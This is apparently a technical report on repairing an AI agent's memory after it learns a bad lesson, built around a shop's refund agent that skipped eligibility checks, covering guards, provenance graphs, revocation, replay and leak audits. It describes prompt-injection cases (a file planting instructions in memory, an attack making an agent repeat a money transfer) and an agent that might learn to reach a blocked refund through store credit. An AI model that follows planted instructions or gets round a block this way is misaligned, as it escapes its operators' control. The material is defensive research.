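On the three benchmarks, the guard lowered the unsafe action rate of agents with skills by 42.7, 23.8 and 46.2 points. It also lowered their accuracy by 2.7 to 7.7 points, but they were still 5.4, 2.7 and 1.5 points more accurate than agents with neither skills nor guard. They were also safer than those agents on every benchmark, so adding the guard improved safety more in this test than removing the skills would have. The unguarded figures exactly match those for Qwen3-30B, so the test appears to cover only that model.

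With the guard, the agent completed 3.1% of harmful tasks on LPS-Bench, down from 55.4%, but it still took an unsafe action in 20.0% of runs. The guard evidently stopped some runs only after the first unsafe action.

### Missed violations and false alarms

An outside check stops only the violations it can detect. Yao and colleagues tested one that blocked tool calls when revoked information appeared in fields meant for identifiers. The information still came out in 92% to 100% of sessions, because the agent put it in free text. At the shop, a payment tool that requires a positive eligibility result would stop the unchecked payments, but it would not stop the agent from promising a refund in the chat or issuing store credit through another tool. It might also accept an order that an earlier session had wrongly marked as eligible. The shop can add a check for each of these problems, but only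 if someone anticipates them.

Stricter checks cause more false alarms. On AgentHarm, the guard reduced accuracy from 69.2% to 58.8% for agents that had no skills and were handling legitimate requests. Long tasks are more likely to be wrongly interrupted because the guard reviews every call. If it wrongly blocks 1% of calls and each block ends the run, about 10% of ten-call tasks will fail (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). Sending blocked calls to an employee would turn most of these failures into delays.

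When a rule is simple enough, plain code is better than a second model for checking it. The shop's payment tool can look for an eligibility result without interpreting anything, so its false alarms would come mainly from failures of the eligibility tool.

The write freeze should stay in place while a check is blocking actions, or every new lesson should at least be audited. Otherwise the agent may save its blocked attempts as experience and learn that store credit goes through when refunds don't.

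### Operator rules and learned entries

Software often puts a playbook in the same prompt as the operator's instructions, and without a label the model may not be able to tell them apart. A sensible arrangement enforces limits on payments, deletion and customer data in code, where no text can change them. The operator's written rules come next. The software labels learned entries, ranks them below those rules, and leaves out any that contradict them. Developers can also train models to favour instructions from privileged sources, but Yao and colleagues regard such preventive defences as imperfect.

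In Claude Code, instruction files written by people and notes written by the agent both load at the start of a session, and Anthropic's documentation describes both as "context, not enforced configuration". A company-wide file loads first, followed by the user's, the project's and any local file. Users cannot exclude the company-wide file, but the software joins all the files together, so none replaces another. Anthropic warns that if two rules conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. In September 2025, Anthropic still described files higher in the hierarchy as taking precedence. The newer wording is a weaker claim and fits the experiments better.

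For limits that must hold, Anthropic directs companies to settings that block particular tools, commands or file paths. It also offers hooks, small programs that run at fixed points, such as before a tool call. Both apply regardless of the model's output.

An emergency correction can easily end up in the wrong place. If a user asks Claude to remember a rule, Claude saves it in its own notes, alongside the bad lesson, unless the user asks for it to go in an instruction file. A correction given only in conversation can disappear when the software condenses a long session, whereas the project's main instruction file reloads from disk. According to *Claude Code Memory*, a user's notes on the product, developers can also set helper agents to skip instruction files, although the company-wide policy still loads. An override in a project file may therefore not reach every helper.

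### When an override is enough

An override can be enough when the harm requires an action that plain code can recognise and block. It is also the better choice when the model tends to make the error even without the learned lesson, as in the tests described earlier, where removing the wrong lesson did not stop the error. For the same reason, the shop should keep its payment check permanently, whatever it does about the memory.

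Removal is necessary when the agent has stored information that it must not keep, such as a home address that a customer has asked the shop to delete. It is also necessary when a lesson affects wording or choices in ways that no check can detect, as the withdrawn preference did, or when other agents read the same memory without the check. A long override is also a problem because the agent can't safely resume learning while new lessons might build on the bad one.

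The refund agent needs both. The payment check stops the unchecked refunds today, but while the rule, the summary and the skill remain, the agent may keep promising customers refunds that the payment tool then rejects.

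## Removing one source and everything derived from it

To remove the refund lesson from memory, the shop has to find the chats it came from and everything the agent made from them. Ideally, the removal would leave intact the sound lessons the agent learned in the same weeks.

Deleting only the original record rarely works, because the agent has usually carried its content into other items. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, planted 71 secrets, such as a door code, in ten long conversations and had Qwen2.5-7B write memory from them. The model copied 60 of the secrets word for word into summaries or stored facts, which would remain after the original message was deleted. They also found that mem0, an open-source memory layer, saves the text of a deleted memory in a history table. Chat products have a similar problem. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the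 Spotless Mind*, gives an example in which Copilot referred to a fact that the user had removed from its saved memories.

The information can survive even when no complete copy does. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) stored the three parts of a code in separate records, and a public rule for combining them. Once the full code was gone from memory, three small models still reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases.

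A skill or plan derived from an item may contain none of its original wording. In the KV cache, the entries for later tokens also reflect the item, because the model computed them with the item in context. When Yao and colleagues cut only the item's own tokens out of the cache, the information still came out in 13%, 63% and 93% of sessions on their three benchmarks. The cut also moved the agent's tool calls further from those of a clean agent, probably because the gap damaged the rest of the cache.

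### Provenance graphs

A *provenance graph* records which stored items the agent made from which others. An arrow runs from each source to each item the agent made from it. An item's *descendants* are all the items you can reach from it by following the arrows. At the shop, arrows run from the three chats (writes 52, 55 and 58) to the weekly summary (write 59), from the summary to the playbook rule (write 61), and from the rule to the quick_refund skill.

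Some arrows in the graph have to pass through the agent's actions, because the rule led to further well-rated chats that now seem to confirm it. A graph that links only stored items to each other would make these later chats look like independent support. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider graph that also includes memory reads, claims, plans, tool calls and answers. With a graph like this, the shop could tell which chats the rule had influenced.

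Before following any arrows, the shop also has to decide which sources are bad. The chat with the eligible customer is a borderline case, because the agent skipped the check there too. If the shop keeps this chat and reruns the learning software, the software could write the same rule from it, but removing the chat would also remove the sound part of the lesson. The shop could compromise by keeping the chat and adding a note that the agent should have checked.

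### Revoking items and rerunning their writes

The simplest repair that uses such a graph comes from Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, a self-published preprint of 2026. It deals with agents that have read a malicious file and saved its instructions. The software logs every object permanently with a list of its parents. Once somebody has named the suspicious sources, recovery works as follows:

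1. The software follows the arrows from those sources and revokes every active memory entry or summary it reaches.
2. It finds the writes that produced the revoked items. For each one, it takes out the revoked inputs, or replaces them with clean versions made earlier in the same repair, and runs the write again. It does not rerun the rest of the session.
3. If it can't clean a write's inputs in this way, for example because the write happened only as a result of the bad source, it falls back to rollback. It restores an earlier state of the whole memory and reruns everything that followed.

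In one test, a travel assistant read a file containing an instruction to consult a restricted document for reimbursement questions. It saved this instruction as a note, along with a genuine reimbursement limit for contractors. Recovery revoked four stored items and reran two writes. The agent then went back to using the public policy document and retained the limit.

Uyar compared six ways of responding on eight chains of tasks. In most tests, a deterministic program made the decisions instead of a language model. The table gives the results for obvious attacks on a memory of separate entries that the agent searches.

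| Response | Attack still works | Useful facts retained | Model calls after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0 | 8 |
| Delete the source | No | 0 | 8 |
| Reset the memory | No | 0 | 8 |
| Revoke, without rerunning | No | 0 | 8 |
| Rollback | No | 0.75 | 17 |
| Revoke and rerun | No | 0.75 | 9 |

Revoking and rerunning retained as much as rollback did, with 9 calls instead of 17. An agent that received no repair used 8 calls, presumably for the later tasks themselves, so revoking and rerunning seems to have added about one call and rollback about nine. Revoking items without rerunning the writes lost all the useful facts, so the rerun is necessary.

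The advantage disappeared when the agent kept one rolling summary and repeatedly rewrote it. The software then fell back to rollback every time and used 17 calls. This is probably hard to avoid, because each version of a rolling summary is based on the previous one, so every version after a bad source enters derives from that source.

The evidence for this method is still thin. In the table, deleting only the source stopped the attack but lost every useful fact, as a full reset did. This conflicts with the studies in which derived copies survived deletion, and suggests that this baseline discarded more than one record. Uyar also ran a live test with Qwen2.5-14B, running two task chains three times each, both from the setting where the method had worked best. The attack continued in all six runs without repair and in none of the six with it, and the repaired agents kept the facts they needed.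 However, these runs repeat only two cases, and in both the malicious file had already been identified. Live runs with summaries were less stable.

Uyar gives a short proof that the repaired memory doesn't depend on the bad sources. The proof assumes that all influence between sessions passes through logged items, the graph has no missing arrows, the named sources include every bad one, and rerunning a write with the same inputs always gives the same output. The shop would have trouble naming every bad source, because more improper refunds may turn up later.

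### Choosing what to rebuild with MemoRepair

Rebuilding one summary and one rule takes little work, but a large store may have hundreds of affected items, and rebuilding a skill can mean running it in a sandbox to check that it works. *MEMOREPAIR* describes a system that chooses which items are worth rebuilding. The system handles corrected sources and changes to tools as well as deletions.

The system defines the affected set as

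C(F) = Reach(F)

where F is the set of invalid sources and Reach(F) contains those sources and everything that the arrows lead to from them. Only arrows that represent actual use count. Many memory stores also link items with similar meanings to help with search, and the system ignores those links here.

1. It withdraws the whole affected set, so the agent can't use any of it during the repair.
2. It decides how each descendant could be rebuilt. It can recompute a cached result, ask a model to write a new summary or skill from the remaining sources, or drop the item. Skills stored in weights need a different kind of repair, which a later section covers.
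3. It selects the items worth rebuilding.
4. It rebuilds them in order, starting with items that others need.
5. It tests each new version and puts it back into service only if it passes and everything it depends on has passed too.

Withdrawing everything first forces the agent to work without sound items for a while. Skipping this step cut repair time by about half in the paper's tests, but left every affected item in use until the repair ended.

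For the selection, each item i has a value wᵢ and a rebuilding cost cᵢ. The system sets xᵢ to 1 if it will rebuild the item and 0 if not, and looks for the choice that gives the highest total:

maximise Σ xᵢ(wᵢ − λcᵢ), with xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever item i needs item j

λ sets how much one unit of cost counts against value. The condition prevents the system from rebuilding an item without its prerequisites. Items the system cannot rebuild stay at 0.

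Suppose a deletion affects three items, and λ is 0.3, the setting used in the paper's main experiments.

| Item | Value | Cost | Score (value − 0.3 × cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 1 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Skill B, which needs A | 3 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Cache C | 1 | 4 | −0.2 |

Summary A is worth rebuilding only because skill B needs it, and together they score 1.3. Adding cache C would lower the total to 1.1, so C stays withdrawn. If λ is below 0.25, C is worth rebuilding too, and if λ is above about 0.44, nothing is. Someone has to estimate the values and costs, and the selection can't be better than those estimates.

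You can compare every combination of three items by hand, but 40 items have more than a trillion combinations. The system therefore turns the problem into a minimum cut, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. It builds a network with a start, an end and one point for each item. An edge runs from the start to each item with a positive score, with capacity equal to that score. An edge runs from each item with a negative score to the end, with capacity equal to the size of the loss. An edge of unlimited capacity runs from each item to each of its prerequisites.

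A cut divides the network into a start side and an end side, and its capacity is the total capacity of the edges that cross from the start side to the end side. Items on the start side are the ones to rebuild. Leaving out an item with a positive score adds that score to the cut's capacity, and including a loss-making item adds the size of its loss. Including an item without its prerequisite would add infinite capacity, so the minimum cut never does that. A selection's total score equals the sum of all positive scores minus the capacity of its cut, so the minimum cut gives the best selection.

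In the example, the start has an edge of 1.8 to B, B has an unlimited edge to A, and A and C have edges of 0.5 and 0.2 to the end. Giving up B would mean cutting the 1.8 edge. Keeping A and B on the start side cuts only the 0.5 edge, so the total is 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3. This method works for a fixed λ. A strict limit on total cost would make the selection a type of knapsack problem, which is much harder to solve in general.

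### How much could be rebuilt

*MEMOREPAIR* reports tests on two benchmarks, ToolBench for tool use and MemoryArena for long tasks that rely on memory. The table compares its selection with trying to rebuild everything that could be rebuilt. The percentages exclude items the system had already decided to drop, so the share of all affected items that were restored is probably even lower.

| Benchmark and change | Rebuilt by selection | Rebuilt by attempting everything | Cost of selection, relative to attempting everything |
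|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, source deleted | 22.4% | 24.6% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, source corrected | 45.1% | 48.8% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, tool changed | 36.5% | 38.7% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, source deleted | 5.1% | 5.5% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, source corrected | 33.1% | 35.6% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, tool changed | 17.0% | 18.4% | 0.64 |

The selection recovers over 90% of what an exhaustive attempt recovers, at 57% to 76% of the cost, but most of the affected items stay out of service either way. The results are worst after a deletion on MemoryArena, where many items need the deleted source as an input. Results are better after a correction because the corrected source can replace the old one. Where possible, operators should therefore correct a faulty record rather than just delete it, unless they have a duty to erase it.

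Given the same changes, six existing memory systems (Mem0, Zep/Graphiti, MemR³, A-MEM, O-Mem and TierMem) left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in service, and 92.4% to 99.7% of later actions used invalid information. None of the six has a feature for withdrawing derived items, so the result mainly shows how far ordinary updating falls short.

MemoRepair left 0% of the affected set in service, but this result follows from the setup. The tests assumed the graph was complete, and the system withdrew the whole affected set before the agent's remaining access to it was measured. Under those conditions, a system that withdrew everything and rebuilt nothing would also score 0%. The reported effect on tasks is calculated from counts of missing and outdated items, so it doesn't show whether agents did their jobs better after the repair.

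A rebuilt item can also be wrong. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could update values that depend on a personal definition, such as a list of important contacts based on the number of recent meetings. The four open-weight models, with up to about 20 billion parameters, rederived at most 25% of the changed values correctly, while exact computation from the records got at least 91% right. Having the model write a small program to do the calculation closed most of the gap, and a Claude model that saw all the relevant records came close to exact computation. Code should therefore rebuild lessons that depend on counts or dates.

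The quality of the tests matters just as much. In MemoRepair's own trials, checking only the format accepted 88.6% of faulty rebuilds, checking only task performance accepted 29.8%, and the full set of checks accepted none.

### Keeping items that have other support

An operator can lose less by keeping derived items that still have a sound source. Wang and colleagues do this for agents whose faulty memories have already led to a wrong answer. Their software traces the steps that depend on the faulty memories, keeps any that also rest on unaffected evidence, and reruns only the steps needed for a new answer.

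On 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support, this method corrected 85.3% of the answers, using 5.7 model calls per case. Having a language model judge what to repair corrected 77.3% and took 9.8 calls. But when Wang and colleagues asked the last question again using the repaired memory, 26.6% of the method's corrected cases failed, compared with 12.1% for the judge. Rerunning nearly every step lowered the failure rate to 7.1% but took 24 calls per case. A correct answer immediately after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the memory is clean.

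The test for other support is lenient, because an item passes if even one source not diagnosed as faulty supports part of it. Of 143 derived memories that the faults might have affected, 141 passed, and the software withdrew none. The software would probably keep the refund rule too, since the chat with the eligible customer counts as a sound source. At the shop, an employee or a second model should check whether the remaining evidence supports the whole rule.

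### Replaying a running session

Repairing the memory store doesn't change a session that is already open. The shop can end a short chat, but ending an agent's session halfway through a long job wastes a lot of work. Yao and colleagues determine how much of the session has to be redone.

They compare the real session with an otherwise identical imaginary one in which the unwanted item never arrives. The two sessions receive the same inputs until the item arrives at step τ, so their states match at every step through τ − 1. The operator can therefore keep this part of the session.

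The steps from τ onwards have to run again, because any of them may reflect the item. If the session has reached step T, their number is

T − τ + 1

Yao and colleagues also prove that no exact method limited to reading saved states and running the agent forward can always do better. In the worst case, every saved state from step τ onwards differs from the clean one, and each run advances the clean session by only one step.

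In a session of 200 steps, removing an item that entered at step 150 means repeating 51 steps. If it entered at step 20, removal means repeating 181, almost as many as starting again. If a monitor had flagged the step-20 item at step 30, only 11 steps would have needed repeating.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. It looks up the item in the provenance graph and finds the step where it first entered.
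2. It returns to the last saved point before that step by cutting the KV cache back to the right length and restoring the tools' environment. The saved points contain only positions and labels, so they take up very little space.
3. It removes the item from the recorded input and keeps the other inputs as they were.
4. It runs the session forward again. Tools that only read information can run on the restored environment or return their recorded results, while tools with real consequences run in simulation.

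In tests with sessions that continued for 12 turns after the item arrived, replay recomputed 133 tokens on average, and a full restart recomputed 1,235. A restart that reused the cache for the unchanged opening, as many servers already can, recomputed 202, so most of the saving does not require the new method. The rest came from knowing which later turns were unrelated to the item, which made up half the turns in this test. When every later turn depended on the item, replay and the cached restart recomputed the same number of tokens.

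The result is exact only under three conditions. The model's output must be repeatable, which a company that rents its model may not be able to guarantee. The agent must not have taken any lasting action outside the session since the item arrived. Finally, the later inputs must be the ones that would have arrived even without the item, which is often false when people are involved. For example, a customer would have written a different reply if the agent had not promised a refund.

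The method is much better suited to agents that read documents or analyse data than to agents that handle support chats, because document and data tools return the same results whatever the agent says.

### What each method requires

| Method | What the operator must know | What the software must keep | What runs again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyar's revocation and replay | All bad sources and all links between stored items | A log of every item and write, and earlier states for the fallback | Affected writes, or everything since the restored state if the fallback is needed |
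| *MEMOREPAIR* | All invalid sources and links, and the value and cost of each rebuild | The remaining sources, and tests for each kind of item | The selected rebuilds and their prerequisites |
| Session replay by Yao and colleagues | The item and the step where it entered | All inputs in order, saved points and a copy of the tools' environment | Every step from the item's arrival |

Session replay needs the least detailed graph because it treats everything after the item's arrival as affected. The other two methods save more work by relying on the graph to identify what the source did not affect, so a missing link does more damage.

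The shop would probably combine them. It would immediately withdraw the summary, the rule and the skill, end any open chats about refunds, and rerun the weekly summary without the bad chats. With so few items, it doesn't need an elaborate selection. The skill can stay withdrawn until somebody writes a version that calls the eligibility tool.

### Missing links

A repair that follows a graph can't reach derived items that the graph leaves out. *MEMOREPAIR* measures the damage from such gaps by removing a small share of the graph's edges at random.

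| Arrows missing | Affected items still in service | Later actions that used invalid information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 19.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 68.5% |

The damage is much larger than the number of missing arrows, presumably because one missing arrow near the source hides everything beyond it. A real system may well miss more than 1%, and its gaps would not be random, since some routes, such as a file the agent edits directly, might never appear in the graph.

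The safest way to record links is to treat everything in the model's context as a source of whatever it writes next. This requires only a log of the prompt, so the software doesn't have to guess what influenced the model. Ameur and colleagues prove that under this rule, anything outside a source's descendants is independent of that source, provided that no other source carries the same information. They also tested an alternative that links each new memory only to the three context items closest to it in meaning. In the test with 71 secrets, the alternative left readable traces of the topic for 13 of them, while linking to the whole context left none.

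But the full rule removes many items that the source never influenced. In a run with a smaller model, forgetting one message removed 58 derived memories on average, compared with 2.5 under the alternative. Ameur and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. If a memory depends on f messages and the operator deletes each message with probability p, the memory survives with probability

(1 − p)ᶠ

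If 1% of messages are deleted, a memory that draws on 100 messages has a 37% chance of surviving, while one that draws on four has a 96% chance. This is why summaries of short stretches lost so much less than summaries of whole sessions in the earlier results. Summaries of short stretches also led to better answers in these tests, so writing memories from a few messages at a time seems a good choice even for an operator who rarely deletes anything.

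Rerunning the lost writes can recover most of the rest. When Ameur and colleagues deleted 1% of messages from a memory built from whole sessions, its question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8. The score returned to 27.9 after the model rewrote the lost summaries from the surviving messages. This works only if the operator kept those messages, and it takes one model call per affected session.

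Deletion in LinEra, the encrypted store that Ameur and colleagues built, also covers forgotten backups. LinEra computes each memory's key from the keys of its sources, so nobody has to find the memories derived from a source before deleting them. It can't delete text that somebody copied out of the system beforehand.

None of this can restore links that nobody recorded. Ding and colleagues point out that systems which condense their memory into lossy summaries have already destroyed the links needed to trace what to delete. An operator could ask a model to guess the missing links from similar wording, but it would probably miss some, judging by the 13 traces above. Without a graph, the only safe assumption is that the source may have affected everything the agent wrote after reading it, which leaves the operator with rollback. A company that expects to need selective removal therefore has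 to record links before anything goes wrong.

### Actions outside the agent

Replay can also cause harm by repeating an action. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent transfers money and then asks a service controlled by the recipient to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a point before the transfer, and the model sends the money again with a newly generated reference number, so the bank treats this as a new transfer. None of the 12 agent frameworks the paper surveyed guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once.

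The simulated tools used by Yao and colleagues avoid this during a repair, and their software also checks call identifiers so that no action happens twice. This check works only if a repeated call keeps the same identifier, so the shop's payment software should create the identifier from fixed details, such as the order number and payment type, instead of having the model generate it. The payment system can then reject a second refund for the same kettle, whatever state the agent is in.

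Simulation prevents new damage but doesn't undo damage already done. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes tool calls in the same graph as memories. When an operator withdraws a belief, such as "order 841 is eligible for a refund", the software finds the actions based on it. It marks the reversible actions for compensation and logs the irreversible ones as escaped effects. It only logs the compensation, so somebody still has to carry it out. The system also classes each tool in advance as reversible or irreversible, which doesn't suit a refund that the shop can cancel only until the payment settles.

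A restore can remove the agent's record of a real payment, and an exact replay can replace that record with a false one. Suppose the shop replays the kettle chat without the refund rule, and the agent refuses the refund. Its new memory records a refusal, although the shop paid the refund weeks ago. If the customer writes again, the agent may start a dispute about money she already has. After a replay, the software should therefore add every real payment to the new memory, without the reasoning behind the payment.

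## Testing whether the behaviour is gone

After the repair, the shop has to find out whether the agent still pays refunds without checks. An employee could search the memory store for the rule or resend the kettle request, but the agent could pass both tests and still have the habit.

### The never-exposed control

A better standard is a *never-exposed control*, an otherwise identical agent that never met the removed item. After a successful reversal, the repaired agent should behave as the control does. Yao and colleagues define this for running sessions. If the model's output is repeatable, the repaired state has to equal the state the agent would have reached without the item. If the output varies from run to run, the two agents' future behaviour has to follow nearly the same distribution:

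D(P_repaired, P_control) ≤ ε

Here P gives the probability of each possible future behaviour, D measures how far apart the two distributions are, and ε is the largest difference the tester accepts.

This standard is stricter than checking that a record is gone, because items derived from it may remain, and stricter than searching replies for a phrase, because an agent can act on a lesson without mentioning it. It also rules out repairs that remove too much. An agent with an empty memory doesn't follow the refund rule, but it has also lost sound lessons that the control still has.

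A repaired agent should sometimes do better than the control. In the tests of wrong lessons described earlier, agents with a corrected lesson made fewer errors than agents without the lesson. If the shop replaces the refund rule with a warning, the repaired agent should outperform the control on refunds and match it elsewhere.

Researchers can build a control by running the same session again without the item. The shop's closest control is version 51 of the memory, from before the first bad chat. That version also lacks every sound lesson learned since, so it is a fair comparison for refund requests but not for tasks that depend on those lessons.

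### Audits of a running session

Yao and colleagues compared several repairs with a control that had run the whole session without the item. They used four tests:

- **An ordinary task** that calls for the removed fact.
- **The six probes** described earlier, all sent to the same repaired state. One revealing answer is enough to count as a leak.
- **Five answers to the same request**, with random variation switched on. This matters because a single clean answer may be luck.
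- **The provider test** described earlier, in which the user has withdrawn an objection to one of two similar providers. It searches for no text and records only the agent's pick. There were 30 cases, each run with the providers in both orders.

The first two columns of results cover three benchmarks, and the third covers one.

| Repair | Leaked in the ordinary task | Leaked under any probe | Leaked in any of five answers | Avoided the provider |
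|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86–100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the memory record | 86–100% | Not reported | Not reported | 100% |
| Remove the source, keep derived items | 39–94% | 73–97% | 100% | 80% |
| Redact the transcript and rebuild | 0% | Not reported | 0% | 100% |
| Replay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Never-exposed control | 0% | 0% | 0% | 32% |

Deleting the record left leakage unchanged at 86%, 97% and 100% on the three benchmarks. On one of them, 98% of the leaks passed through arguments that direct a tool call, so a tester has to read the tool calls as well as the replies.

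Agents in the last column, which had lost the source but kept the derived items, still acted on the withdrawn preference in 80% of cases without mentioning it. The control's rate was 32%, so the preference accounts for about 48 percentage points.

Redacting every forbidden phrase from the whole transcript had no effect on the choice. The list did not include the provider's name, and when Yao and colleagues added it, avoidance fell to 35%, close to the control. Redaction can therefore work, but only if it covers every derived item and someone knows in advance which words to remove.

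The control also exposes faulty tests. Yao and colleagues ran every probe on it and dropped any that reported a leak, since the control had nothing to leak. They ruled out using a language model as judge because it reported leaks in 34% of control sessions, all of them false positives. Without a control, a tester using that judge would have rejected many good repairs.

Replay matched the full reset on every test. With the same random seeds, it produced the control's exact text in all 450 draws. With different seeds, four measures of behaviour showed no detectable difference, though Yao and colleagues note that this does not prove the two are equivalent. The probe tests used only 30 sessions per benchmark, so a leak rate of several percent could have gone unnoticed. The proof behind replay is stronger evidence than these tests, but it holds only under the conditions given earlier.

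### Disclosure, reinsertion and later recall

A removed item can also come back in a later session. In their survey of memory security, Lin and colleagues describe three benchmarks that extend the audit in different ways: AfterDeleteBench, Bemula and AUBench.

For AfterDeleteBench, Saleh and colleagues gave an agent an invented secret, had software build a summary, and then deleted the original record. A matched control went through the same steps with a neutral message. One direct question recovered the secret from 68% of the agents given it in one set of 200 pairs and 64% in another, but from none of the controls. The software had copied the records into the summary word for word, so a copy was certain to survive. The figures therefore measure how readily a model reveals a leftover copy, not how often real products leave one.

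The benchmark measures three events separately: the agent reveals the secret, writes it back to memory, and reveals it again in a new session. A filter that blocked the write-back did not prevent the first disclosure, and the agent could still find the secret in the old summary. But write-back can make recall more reliable, so an audit that allows it can put back what the repair removed. Among 76 cases in which Qwen2.5-7B had revealed the secret, it revealed it again in a new session in 64 cases without write-back and in all 76 with it. The effect was smaller or absent in the other two models.

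Automatic scoring can miss disclosures. The original prompts specified one answer format, but the scoring program checked for another. Under those prompts, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 had official recovery rates of zero, but in one set their raw replies contained the complete secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. Once the formats matched, the rates rose to 72% and 75%. Testers should keep the raw replies and read a sample of those scored as not revealing the secret.

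Tests can also miss partial leaks. When Saleh and colleagues removed one part of a three-part code, no model recovered the whole code, but each of the other parts still appeared in 69 to 104 of 104 cases.

### What the agent stored and what it lost

An agent that never stored a fact will seem to have forgotten it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, designed the Bemula benchmark to avoid counting this as forgetting. It has 50 long dialogues with 135 requests to forget something, such as a single fact, everything about a topic, or a conclusion that follows from other facts but was never stated by the user.

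Each dialogue also has a version in which small talk replaces the request to forget. A system that can't recall the fact in that version gets no credit for forgetting it in the other. Bemula's control is an agent that still has the information, whereas the control in AfterDeleteBench never had it. A thorough test needs both controls, because the first shows that the test can detect retained information and the second shows how an agent that never had it behaves.

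The questions test whether the system stored the fact, whether the fact is gone, whether unrelated facts survive, whether the system can still learn a new fact of the same kind, and whether pressure such as role play or yes-or-no guessing can draw out the old fact.

Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems with three underlying models. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%) end to end, and most passed none. They either left the information open to simple attacks or deleted far more than the user had asked. The shop's task is easier in one respect, because an operator can edit the memory directly, whereas these systems had to work out from ordinary conversation what to delete.

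Ohrimenko measured both kinds of error for DellM, a chat system that links each reply to the messages in the model's context and deletes a message together with all its descendants. To limit the number of descendants, DellM retrieves at most five earlier messages per request. On 100 invented personas, accuracy on the deleted facts fell from 100% to 2.5%, compared with 1% to 1.7% for models without memory. Accuracy on the other facts stayed at 100%.

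For 20 of the personas, Ohrimenko also tried deleting every message with a similar meaning. This matched DellM's deletion rate only when the similarity threshold was so low that accuracy on the other facts fell to 25.8%.

DellM records no link between two related messages if the model wrote neither. Suppose a user says that she lives in Paris and later mentions running beside the Seine. If only the first message is deleted, the second still suggests where she lives. A test should therefore include questions that the remaining messages could answer.

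### Testing the whole agent

A repair can appear to work in one component but fail in the complete agent. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, built AUBench to test weights, memory and tools together. They used three methods to try to remove some of the facts about invented authors that two small models had learned from the models' weights. They then tested each model alone, with a memory store, with a search tool, and with both. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on the authors it should have forgotten. The score measures word overlap with the correct answers, so lower is better here.

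| Unlearning method | Weights alone | With memory | With memory and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 20.9 | 22.0 | 14.5 |
| KL minimisation | 16.8 | 30.1 | 36.9 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 21.9 | 27.5 | 18.3 |

KL minimisation scored best when the model was tested alone but worst in the complete agent, so an operator who tested only the weights would have chosen the wrong method.

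The cause is less clear. The paper's text attributes the rise to memory restoring the forgotten facts, but according to a note to its first figure, the memory and search stores held no record of those authors. If the note is right, memory may only have helped the model write fuller answers that share more words with the correct ones. The score on authors the model should remember also rose, from 19.1 to 63.0.

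Low scores are also ambiguous. With search alone, Qwen3-8B returned nothing for 24.5% to 58.0% of the questions about forgotten authors, which is a malfunction rather than forgetting. The paper describes a reference agent that never learned about these authors. Comparing results with that agent's would help to resolve these ambiguities, but the main results do not include this comparison.

### How many runs

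If the repaired agent repeats the fault with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs without a failure, this gives 0.0099, the limit of about 1% mentioned earlier. When no run fails, the limit is approximately 3/n. A single failure in the 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

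The limit applies only to the mix of requests in the test. If ten of the 300 requests involve an eligibility tool that times out, the limit for that situation is 26%, even if the agent handled all ten correctly. The runs also have to be independent. Sending one request 300 times tests only that request, and if the model always gives the same answer, the 300 runs provide no more evidence than one.

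### When the control also fails

A target of zero makes sense only if the control almost never shows the behaviour. In another of Ohrimenko's tests, the control was a model with no memory of a set of invented authors, yet a language model judged 32.5% of its answers about them correct. With the same answering model, DellM scored 27.5% after deletion. With a second answering model, DellM scored 37.5%, which would look like a failed deletion without the control's 35% for comparison. There were 40 questions, so these gaps amount to one or two answers.

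The shop has the same problem. During the diagnosis, the agent paid an unchecked refund in one of 40 runs with its memory off. If the true rate is 2.5%, a perfectly repaired agent would still pay an average of seven or eight unchecked refunds in 300 runs, so it would almost always fail a test that required zero.

So the shop also has to run the control 300 times and compare the two rates. If both are near 2.5%, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. If both are near 32%, as in the provider test, the margin is about 7.5 points, and reducing it to one point would take around 16,700 runs per agent. A tester should therefore look for requests on which the control rarely fails.

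A small test seldom finds a significant difference, so finding none isn't enough to show that the repair worked. The shop should decide beforehand how large a difference it can accept, and pass the repair only if the measured difference, plus or minus its margin of error, stays within that limit. Yao and colleagues leave this kind of equivalence test to future work.

An agent that matches the control may still be unsafe, since both may behave badly. Lin and colleagues' survey therefore also requires an absolute limit. For each deleted item, the probability that a question exposes it must stay at or below a value set before testing, across a stated set of questions and ways of reaching the memory. The shop can compare its agent with the control to check whether the lesson is gone, but it needs the absolute rate to judge whether to trust the agent with payments.

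### A test plan for the refund agent

The shop runs the tests in a sandbox with simulated payments, using three agents: a copy from before the repair, the repaired agent, and the control. It switches off the payment check added as an override, because that check would stop the refunds even if the habit remained. The unrepaired copy should still fail in about 30 of 40 kettle cases. If it doesn't, the sandbox is not reproducing the fault.

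| Test | Example | What the shop wants to see |
|---|---|---|
| Original failures | The kettle delivered 50 days ago, with the eligibility tool timing out | No more unchecked refunds than from the control |
| Paraphrases | A toaster instead of a kettle, a polite customer, a message in another language | The same |
| Other routes | Store credit, a promise in the chat, an order that an earlier session marked as eligible | No more improper offers than from the control |
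| Free choice | A slow check and no instruction on whether to wait | The agent skips the check no more often than the control |
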